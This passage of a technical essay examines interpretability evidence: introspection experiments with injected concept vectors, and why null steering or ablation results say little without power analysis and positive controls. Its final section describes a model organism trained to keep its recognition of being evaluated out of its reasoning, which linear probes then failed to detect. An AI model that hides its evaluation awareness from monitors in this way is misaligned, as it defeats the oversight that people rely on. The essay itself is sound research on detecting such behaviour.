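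A general push toward one answer cannot explain these results, because it would favour the same answer wherever the injection was. The results show that information about the disturbance's position and size reaches the output, which is more than the yes/no test showed for this model.

Yet the model may not represent the disturbance as an injection. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the injected sentence in every trial. If altered tokens attract attention, the model could copy the number next to them. The prompt also ended with the start of an answer that claimed a detection, so the model only had to supply the number. One could test this explanation by asking an unrelated question, such as which sentence is the most old-fashioned. If the model still chose the injected sentence, its accuracy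 at locating injections would reflect attention to altered tokens rather than a report about its state.

### Models that detect an injection and answer "apple"

In Lederman and Mahowald's replication, claims to have detected an injected concept were much more common than correct names for it. The rates below vary with the injection layer and cover only coherent answers.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
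|---|---|---|
| Claimed a detection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False claims on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models. It seems to be a default for Qwen, since the unsteered model gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01% on the same request, so something else must explain Llama's preference. Wrong guesses in both models also tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.

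Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect a disturbance without identifying the concept. On this view, when a model names the concept correctly, it does so because the injection steers it towards the word, as in ordinary steering. They argue that if the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept, but the wrong guesses are unrelated to it.

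The grading weakens this argument. The grading model had instructions to be very lenient and to count any semantically related answer as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", so related guesses could not appear among the wrong ones. The frequent guess of "apple" is still good evidence that many claims of detection come without the right content, but not that all of them do. At Llama's best layer, the grader accepted the named concept in about four in ten claims.

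Three further experiments test whether detection and naming can occur separately. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the word for the injected concept, such as "Bread". This improved naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. Without an injection, the out-of-place word never led either model to claim one.

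In the second, they steered Qwen only while it read the prompt. Detection rates changed little, but from layer 50 onwards the model mentioned the concept much less often than under continuous steering. This suggests the model often relies on steering during the answer to name the concept at these layers. However, at layers 20 to 40, which include those where the control with another model had worked best, stopping early did not significantly change how often the model mentioned the concept. Whatever led the model to the right word there was already in place when it began to answer.

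The third concerned timing. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words with injections at layer 20 and about 43 words with injections at layer 35. The delay would fit steering that gradually draws the model away from "apple", but it would also fit slow recognition.

### When content affects the report

The content of a vector mattered in another of Lindsey's experiments. Lindsey forced Claude to answer a prompt with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended.

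*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports two controls for this result. Injecting vectors for random concepts did not cause a similar reduction, and neither did injecting the right vector after the forced word, during the follow-up question. A general push towards one answer cannot explain this pattern, nor can detection of an abnormality regardless of its content.

But the model may not have recognised an earlier intention. The injected vector might have had the same effect as an earlier mention of bread, which would make "bread" a more reasonable reply. Claude could still copy out the original sentence correctly, so the vector had not overwritten the text, but it could have added information to the context. The experiment shows that Claude's answer depends on the content of earlier activations, but not whether Claude represents that content as a past intention.

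### Trials that manipulate only the prompt

Lindsey's experiment has only normal trials and injection trials, so every abnormal state in it is an injected one. A detector of abnormal states would therefore give the same answers as a detector of injections. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) distinguishes the two detectors by adding "gaslight" trials, which begin with text telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, such as olives, and must mention it in every response. The researchers don't alter the activations in these trials.

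When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", several models often answered "injection" on gaslight trials. The clearest case was Gemma 3 27B, which gave that answer on 48.5% of gaslight trials but only 10.9% of real injection trials. It never gave that answer when nothing had happened. An "injection" answer from this model therefore does not show that an injection occurred.

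The result is weaker evidence about what produces the reports on real injection trials. A model told to bring up olives in every response can obey by claiming that a thought about olives was injected. Some "yes" answers on gaslight trials may therefore come from following instructions rather than from an abnormal state. Lindsey's version of the question would help here because it let the model discuss a concept without claiming to have detected an injected thought.

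Singh and colleagues also gave the models a third answer, "prompt manipulation". These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one of the two wordings they tried, in percent:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a vector | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

On injection trials, the model chose almost equally between injection and prompt manipulation, so it could not reliably tell what had happened. Its answers still contained some information, since it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. But it also answered "prompt manipulation" more often after injections than after manipulated prompts. A signal that something is abnormal would produce this pattern if it were stronger for injections. With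 the other wording, the model's answers were near chance. None of the models that passed the two-answer test could reliably distinguish injection from prompt manipulation.

Singh and colleagues conclude that success in a test with two answers cannot establish that a model introspects, and they would not accept success with three answers as proof either. They do not conclude that the models lack introspection. As an example, they give a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds a threshold, which could detect most injections without representing anything about the model's own processing. Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered activation almost surely matches none that a prompt can produce, so there is a difference for a rule of this kind to exploit.

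Singh and colleagues require introspection to involve a second-order representation, which is a representation of another internal state. Lindsey also lists this as a criterion but acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for it. They therefore disagree less about the answers the models give than about whether those answers justify the phrase "introspective awareness".

### Random noise, circuits and trained detectors

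In Lindsey's experiment, random vectors triggered fewer reports than concept vectors of the same size, so the model was not simply reporting any disturbance of a given size. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 claimed a detection in only 9 of 100 trials. Comparing this with the 20% success rate for concept vectors understates the difference, because success also required naming the concept correctly, and a random vector has no concept to name.

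Lindsey built each concept vector by subtracting an average over other words, so its negative has no obvious meaning. However, at strength 4 Opus 4.1 detected the negatives about as well as the concept vectors, and the concepts it then named followed no clear pattern. Detection in Claude therefore depends on the direction of the vector but doesn't seem to require a recognisable concept, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account of the open models.

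*Latent Introspection*, a 2026 paper by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, reports a sharper contrast. Concept vectors raised "yes" by 21.1 percentage points, while matched noise moved it by only 0.24. The researchers also checked unrelated control questions. These controls are strong evidence that the effect is neither a general push toward "yes" nor the result of any disturbance of the same size. However, noise may disturb the computation far less than a concept vector of equal length, so a detector of abnormal processing could respond to the concept vector and not to the noise.

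The same paper also provides evidence on whether a model can identify an injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered the model only on an earlier part of the text, and found that the stored activations still distinguished the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of steering persist, but object that the vector may only have made the concept's word more probable. The model could then choose the word from a list without recognizing that the concept had been injected.

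In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues traced a circuit behind the reports and measured false positives. A circuit can show that a "yes" comes from intermediate steps that respond to the disturbance, rather than from a vector that directly raises the logit of "yes". The circuit could still be a detector of unusual activations, such as the threshold rule. Singh and colleagues regard this work as a first step towards the mechanistic evidence they ask for, which would need to show a separate process that represents the model's own states.

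Training can make detection far more reliable. According to Singh and colleagues, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 32B that detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives. This shows that the model contains the information needed for detection, but not that it used that information before training. Fine-tuning may have created a new mechanism, perhaps one that responds only to the kind of vector used in training. Tests on noise and on mismatched concepts can narrow down what the model has learned. If it reports an injection when the vector is noise, its detection does not depend on a concept being present, and if it names the wrong concept, it can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

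### Different models and different claims

The experiments differ in more than their conclusions:

| Study | Models | Where the vector went in | Layer where the effect was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | question and answer | about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | one sentence of the prompt | layer 2, for finding the sentence |
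| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B | question and answer | layer 30, for claims of detection |
| Singh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and others | the question, for most models | layer 2, for Llama 3.1 70B |

The studies appear to conflict most sharply over how much of the result comes from injection pushing the model towards "yes". This push explains everything in Hahami and colleagues' yes/no test, but little in the unrelated questions asked by Lindsey and by Lederman and Mahowald. However, the studies used different models, and Hahami and colleagues' small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also did poorly in Singh and colleagues' test with two answers, where it claimed an injection on 19.6% of untouched trials and 35.8% of injection trials. Hahami and colleagues suggest that detection might require a larger model. They also injected at other tokens and measured logits instead of written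 answers, and these differences could explain the conflict too.

Lederman and Mahowald's results are compatible with those of Singh and colleagues because they concern different steps. Lederman and Mahowald accept that large open models can detect something unusual, but dispute that the models identify its content. Singh and colleagues examined what this detection responds to and found no good evidence that it responds to injections specifically. The best-supported reading is therefore that a "yes" from a large open model reflects both the detection of something abnormal and a tendency to say "yes" to prompts of this kind.

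The case for identification is somewhat better in Claude, because the content of the injected concept affected its answers about the forced word. But researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject vectors into Claude, so nobody else has run the gaslight trials on it or asked it the question about feeling hands on it. Until someone does, the 20% success rate is evidence that Opus 4 and 4.1 can detect a disturbance, and weaker evidence that they recognise it as an injected thought.

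Lindsey notes that concept injection puts a model in a setting unlike any in its training or use. Even if a model correctly reports an injected concept, the report might depend on a pathway that is inactive on every ordinary prompt. The report would then not show whether the model's everyday statements about its own reasoning are accurate. The experiment with the forced word is closer to ordinary use, because Claude disowned a word it had not chosen even before any injection.

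## Why a null steering result says little by itself

When steering along a concept's vector leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, it is tempting to conclude that the model does not use the concept. The full argument is longer:

1. Steering along v caused no detectable change in behaviour B.
2. The vector v lies along the direction through which the model would use concept C.
3. The researcher steered at a layer and strength where the change could reach the output.
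4. No other part of the network made up for the change.
5. The measure of B would register the effect.
6. There was enough data to tell the effect from noise.
7. So the model does not use C to produce B.

If the model uses C, a null result means that at least one of premises 2 to 6 is false, but it doesn't show which. Even if they all hold, the model may need something besides C, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, which fires only when both A and B do.

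A null result means that steering had no detectable effect on the behaviour. If steering with a negative strength makes a model's reviews gloomier, the result is not null. SteerCheck's non-pass was not a null result either, because that vector changed the behaviour a great deal.

### The best detector is not the best lever

Researchers often steer along a direction that they found with a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that detects a concept best also changes it best. They compared a whole family of directions:

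w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids dimensions where the activations vary a lot within each group, which helps a probe. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ, which CAA uses.

An invented example shows how much the probe's direction can differ from Δμ. Let Δμ = (3, 1), and let the variances within each group be 9 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second. With λ = 0, the probe's direction is proportional to (3/9, 1/0.25), or about (0.08, 1.00) when scaled to length 1. The group means are 2.24 standard deviations apart along this direction and 1.11 along Δμ, so the probe's direction separates the groups about twice as well. But suppose the later layers read the concept from the first dimension.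 A step of length 1 along Δμ moves that dimension by 0.95, while an equal step along the probe's direction moves it by only 0.08. A researcher who steered with the probe could easily see no effect, even though the model uses the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, giving every direction the same off-target KL. At the main layer, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions in all six combinations of model and concept. They also predicted that, across ten depths, the best steering directions would lie at least as far toward the mean difference as the best probing directions, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth. Because the prediction allows ties, the count is better evidence of a consistent tendency than of a large gap. The directions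 come from a formula, and trained probes may behave differently.

A null result along a probe's direction is therefore a reason to try the mean difference before drawing conclusions about the concept.

### Three ablations of a capitulation direction

An imprecise estimate of the right direction can also cause a null result. If the model's own direction is u and the researcher ablates v̂, the fraction of an activation's component along u that disappears is

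1 − (remaining / original) = (u·v̂)²

With a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablation removes only a quarter of that component. The later layers can still read the rest.

This may be relevant to Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one because the user objects. For each model, they computed a direction as the mean difference in activations between conversations where it switched and those where it held firm, comparing answers to the same question. They scored each direction by AUROC, the chance that a random conversation with a switch has a higher projection onto the direction than a random one where the model held firm. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and they had set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction. They then ablated the direction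 at every layer.

| Model | Probe score | Questions | Change in switches, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 177 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 150 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of the probe predicts whether ablation matters, and that ablating the two weaker directions has no effect. The data don't support this for the smaller Qwen model. The interval for that model's effect includes −4.8, the full effect measured in the larger model. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.7, so the experiment doesn't show that the two effects differ.

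The null result for Llama is more informative because its interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points. However, Llama fell into repetition loops in 13% of conversations in the software used for the ablations, both with and without the ablation, compared with under 1% in the software used for the behavioural tests. The null result therefore comes from a model that was already behaving abnormally.

The pattern across the three models may be real, but the models also differ in size and family, and three models are too few to tell whether those differences explain it instead. A low probe score could mean that the model has no such direction, or that the researchers estimated the direction poorly from the 61 to 84 questions on which each model both switched and held firm.

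### Layers where steering has no effect

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* shows how much a null result can depend on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, probes for five kinds of task were over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering raised the target word's probability by 0.004 at the layer where the probe did best, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best.

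To predict where steering would work, the paper applied the model's unembedding to the activations at each layer and counted how often the top token was the right answer. The share was zero in all five tasks up to layer 15. But the activations at layer 15 already contained the information, in a form the unembedding could not decode. When a small neural network corrected those activations, the unembedding gave the right answer more than 70% of the time.

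In one test, a researcher steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model and a common default, left the completions unchanged. With steering at layer 22, the completions placed Big Ben in Paris. Testing only layer 13 would have given a null result for a concept that can be steered at a later layer.

In each of five models, the correlation between a concept's highest share at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91, across 24 concepts with two possible answers. Some of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with a share above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the models and stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

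The layers where steering works are also those where the vector raises the target word's score most directly. Success there may come from a shift towards certain output words, so it doesn't prove that the model uses the concept at that layer. By the same reasoning, a null result at an earlier layer doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept there.

The paper also grouped the prompts on which steering failed into four types, using measurements such as each prompt's projection on the steering direction and how much a small random push changed the output. The percentages are ranges over three kinds of task.

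| Type of failure | Share of failures | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative projection on the steering direction |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | The activation looks like a successful one, and the right word ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | Small random pushes change the output a lot |
| Low engagement | about 10% | Small pushes change little, and the projection is low |

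The paper attributes the first type to a lack of knowledge: the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. Only this type comes close to showing that the model lacks the concept. In the second type, steering may have nearly worked, but a measure that counts only the top word misses it. The percentages are a rough guide because the ranges are wide and the groups overlap somewhat, but they show that failures on the same task can have different causes.

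### Self-repair

After an ablation, later parts of the network may make up for what is missing. This self-repair can hide the role of a component the model uses. In 2022, researchers tracing the name circuit in GPT-2 small ablated the heads that copy the right name, and backup heads took over part of the job. McGrath and colleagues described self-repair more generally in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated an attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so practice at coping with missing activations cannot fully explain it.

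There are at least three ways in which it can work.

- Backup: a later head does the same job when the first head's signal is missing.
- Less suppression: a later MLP normally lowers the score of the leading answer, and lowers it less when the ablation has already done so.
- Normalisation: removing a component shortens the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges what remains.

To see the effect of normalisation, suppose the final activation is (6, 8), where the first entry favours the right answer. Its length is 10, so normalising it to length 1 gives a first entry of 0.60. Ablating a head that wrote (2, 2) leaves (4, 6), which has length 7.2 and a normalised first entry of 0.55. The head supplied a third of the support for the right answer, but ablating it reduces the normalised first entry by only 8%. If the head had written (2, 4) instead, ablating it would leave (4, 4), and the normalised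 first entry would rise to 0.71.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts, the later layers overcorrected.

Suppose a researcher ablates five attention heads and the right answer's score falls only from 10 to 9.75. The heads may do little, or later layers may have compensated for their loss, which is called self-repair. The researcher can check by repeating the ablation while holding the later components at their original values. If the score now falls to 8.5, the heads contributed 1.5 and self-repair restored 1.25 of it. The researcher can also ablate the suspected backups at the same time, but a larger ablation is more likely to damage the model.

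The model uses those five heads in ordinary runs, but self-repair lets it do without them. A null ablation result is therefore evidence that a model doesn't need a component, but it may be almost no evidence about whether the model ordinarily uses it.

Something similar may happen during steering. Liu's paper on medical questions, discussed below, cites 2026 work by McKenzie and colleagues that identified circuits which counteract steering. In the concept injection experiments, some models also reported a disturbance. But a model could notice a disturbance without counteracting it, and later layers could cancel the steering without representing that anyone had steered the model. The evidence that models can counteract steering is therefore better than the evidence that they do so because they have noticed it. Neither is a good default explanation for a null result, since one would first have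 to show that the effect of steering reached the later layers and shrank there.

### A measure that could miss the effect

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, the finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after an open loss, such as a fall in a share they haven't sold, than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett computed the mean difference between open and settled outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The settled version had the higher projection onto this difference in 91% of new prompt pairs.

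They then steered the model along this direction and asked it for two whole numbers, a bet between 1 and 1,000 francs and a preference for risk from 1 to 5. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs with positive steering strengths, and by 12 francs with a negative one. The median change was zero in every condition. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the model represents whether an outcome is settled, but this direction does not reliably control its choices.

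A median change of zero is weak evidence that steering has no effect. If steering left just over half of the answers unchanged and raised the rest by 100 francs, the median change would still be zero. The averages would show such an effect, but Walsh and Barkett give no intervals for them, so we can't tell whether 15 francs is noise or how large an effect the data rule out.

Malformed answers are another problem. With the negative strength, 222 of 648 responses did not contain exactly two whole numbers. The failure rate was 49% on prompts written by the model Sonnet and 21% on those written by GPT-5.4. Walsh and Barkett analysed the well-formed answers separately and found the same pattern. But excluding the malformed answers removes about a third of the responses, and if steering disrupts the format most on the prompts where it has the most influence, the remaining answers will understate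 its effect.

When the true effect of steering is much smaller than the noise, the estimated effects of positive and negative steering can easily have the same sign by chance. The paper's argument that the steering was strong enough therefore does not follow, because it assumes that positive and negative steering would have moved the bets in opposite directions even if the push was too weak.

Walsh and Barkett's observations without steering are better evidence than their null steering result. Within matched pairs, a larger difference in projection did not go with a larger difference in the bet (correlation 0.07). This is what one would expect if the direction did not influence the choice, and it does not depend on the strength or side effects of steering. But it applies only to this direction, and they limit their null result to one layer of one model.

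### How much data a null result needs

Suppose a model shows a behaviour on 20% of prompts. A researcher tests 200 prompts without steering and 200 others with it, and hopes to detect a change of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.04

or 4 points. A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 7.8 points. If the true effect is 5 points, this happens about 24% of the time. This probability is the power of the experiment, and here it means that three out of four such experiments would miss the effect. Reaching a power of 80% would take roughly 1,000 prompts per group.

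The power determines how much a null result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a researcher considers an effect of 5 points and no effect equally likely. A null result has a probability of 76% if the effect is 5 points and 95% if there is no effect, so it raises the probability of no effect from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.76), or 56%. With a power of 80%, a null result would raise that probability to 83%.

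Testing the same prompts with and without steering can reduce noise, because only prompts on which the behaviour changes contribute to it. If steering makes the behaviour appear on 12 of 200 prompts and disappear on 2, the net change is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. If it appears on 35 and disappears on 25, the net change is the same but the standard error is 3.9, almost as large as with separate groups of prompts.

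A non-significant result is not evidence that the effect is negligible. Showing that requires an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus that margin. In the example with 200 prompts per group, an observed difference of exactly zero has a 90% interval from −6.6 to +6.6 points, so it would fail the test for any margin smaller than 6.6 points.

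### An equivalence claim about medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a null result with an equivalence test, which is rare. The study looked at medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe could tell these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class. Liu then tried to correct the failures with 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions.

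In the main configuration, accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The 90% interval ran from −2.4 to +2.0, within the 2.5-point margin Liu had chosen, so the result passed the equivalence test by the usual rules (p = 0.039), but only just. A further drop of two or three correct answers out of 1,273 questions would have made it fail. A gain of 2 points, about 25 more correct answers, is also compatible with the data.

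Liu puts the power of each test at about 20%. The interval implies a standard error of 1.3 points, at which a vector with no effect would pass the equivalence test only about one time in five. Other configurations gave changes such as −1.6 and +1.6 points, neither significantly different from zero. If their standard errors were similar, these would not have passed the equivalence test. However, steering along a direction shared by all the types of failure lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

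Liu relies more on a joint argument that if the true effect were at least 2.5 points, the probability of seeing every configuration near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. A number this small comes from multiplying probabilities, and 0.30 to the 29th power is about 10⁻¹⁵. Multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent, but the configurations share the same questions and model, and many of their vectors come from the same labelled examples. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the joint probability would be 0.30, as for a single test.

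For a less extreme case, suppose any two configurations have errors with a correlation of 0.5. The number of independent tests that would be equally informative about the average effect is

29 / (1 + 28 × 0.5) = 1.9

The 29 configurations would then be worth about two. The actual correlation may be lower, but the argument needs an estimate of it.

Even with independence, the calculation also assumes that every configuration has an effect of at least 2.5 points. More realistically, only one or two of the 29 may work, perhaps because of their layer. In that case, the failures of the others are no evidence about the ones that work. And if all the vectors point in a poor direction, they will all fail, however many there are.

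Liu's other experiments show why the null steering result isn't enough to conclude that the model doesn't use the direction. In the three conditions for which Liu saved full responses, steering changed 38–56% of the answers, so the vectors did affect the model, even though they didn't make it more accurate overall. Ablating the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (p = 0.010), while ablating ten random directions on a subset of 300 questions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. This suggests that the direction matters for the answers, or that it overlaps with something that does.

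Liu trained a small neural network on the same labels to adjust the activations, and it raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. The gain is modest and comes from a single test, but it suggests that steering failed partly because it added a fixed vector to every activation. Liu therefore limits the conclusion to fixed linear steering.

### Positive controls

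A positive control tests the method on a case where the effect is known to exist. It can rule out broken code, but it supports the other premises only if it resembles the main experiment. Ideally, it uses the same model and layer, a similar steering strength, and an effect about as large as the one being tested for. The controls in these studies fall short of this in different ways.

| Study | Positive control | Result | What it leaves open |
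|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Steering towards refusal on 50 borderline prompts | Refusals rose from 4 to 9 | Whether steering can improve multi-step reasoning |
| Walsh and Barkett | Steering the model's judgement of whether an outcome is settled | "Settled" rose from 14.0% to 19.8% of answers | Whether the direction was strong enough to affect bets |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Finding a direction that separates conversations with and without an objection | Perfect separation in all eight models | Whether ablating a direction changes behaviour |

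Liu's control shows that the code works and that the sign of the vector matters. Seven prompts drew more refusals when steered in one direction than in the other, and none showed the reverse (one-sided p = 0.008). But the control used later layers than the medical sweep, and strengths of up to 6, while the sweep stopped at 3. Liu calls the control a lower bound because no one has yet established a multi-step reasoning task on which this kind of steering reliably works.

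Walsh and Barkett's control comes closest to testing the concept itself, because it asks the model directly whether an outcome is settled. Steering barely changed the answers, so their null result on bets is unsurprising. The control also used a slightly different direction, computed from all the pairs, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice, so Walsh and Barkett treat it as diagnostic.

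A good positive control makes a null result more informative because it raises the probability that the vector, layer and strength were suitable. Suppose that probability is only 50% in the experiment with 80% power. If the model does use the concept, the probability of a null result is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.575. A null result therefore raises the probability that the model does not use the concept from 50% to only 62%, compared with 83% if the researcher could be sure of the set-up. Testing more prompts would not close this gap, because the vector, layer or strength could still be unsuitable.

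### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can also train the positive control into a model. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. When a probe detects no evaluation awareness, researchers normally can't tell whether the probe failed or the model didn't recognise the test.

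Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the sign and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. The sign in the final answer serves as a label for each conversation. When a system prompt identified the model as a member of that family, it produced the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions and 14.8% of ordinary user conversations. When the prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0% to 94.3%.

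They then tested ten linear probes, 22 readings of the activations through the model's vocabulary, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. All three methods came from the original model, so they could not have learned what the sign means, and they read the activations before the sign appeared. None consistently predicted the sign better than chance. Without the label, a researcher might have taken these null results as evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

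The label is imperfect. On a benchmark of agentic misalignment, which is also an evaluation, the sign appeared in only 0.2% of answers, so it may depend more on whether a prompt looks like an exam question than on whether the model understands the situation. The extra training may also have moved the representation, so that methods built on the original model miss it. Both possibilities leave the cause of the methods' failure uncertain.

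This experiment is about reading activations, but the same approach works for steering. Donnelly and colleagues describe earlier work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to add type hints to its Python code only when it believed it was being evaluated. Steering that model towards deployment reduced the behaviour. Their result shows that such steering can work on planted evaluation awareness, and researchers need this kind of evidence to interpret a later null result. The evidence would be weaker if the planted behaviour were easier to steer than one that arose in ordinary training, so the planted effect should be about as small and as hard to find as the one the researcher hopes to rule out.
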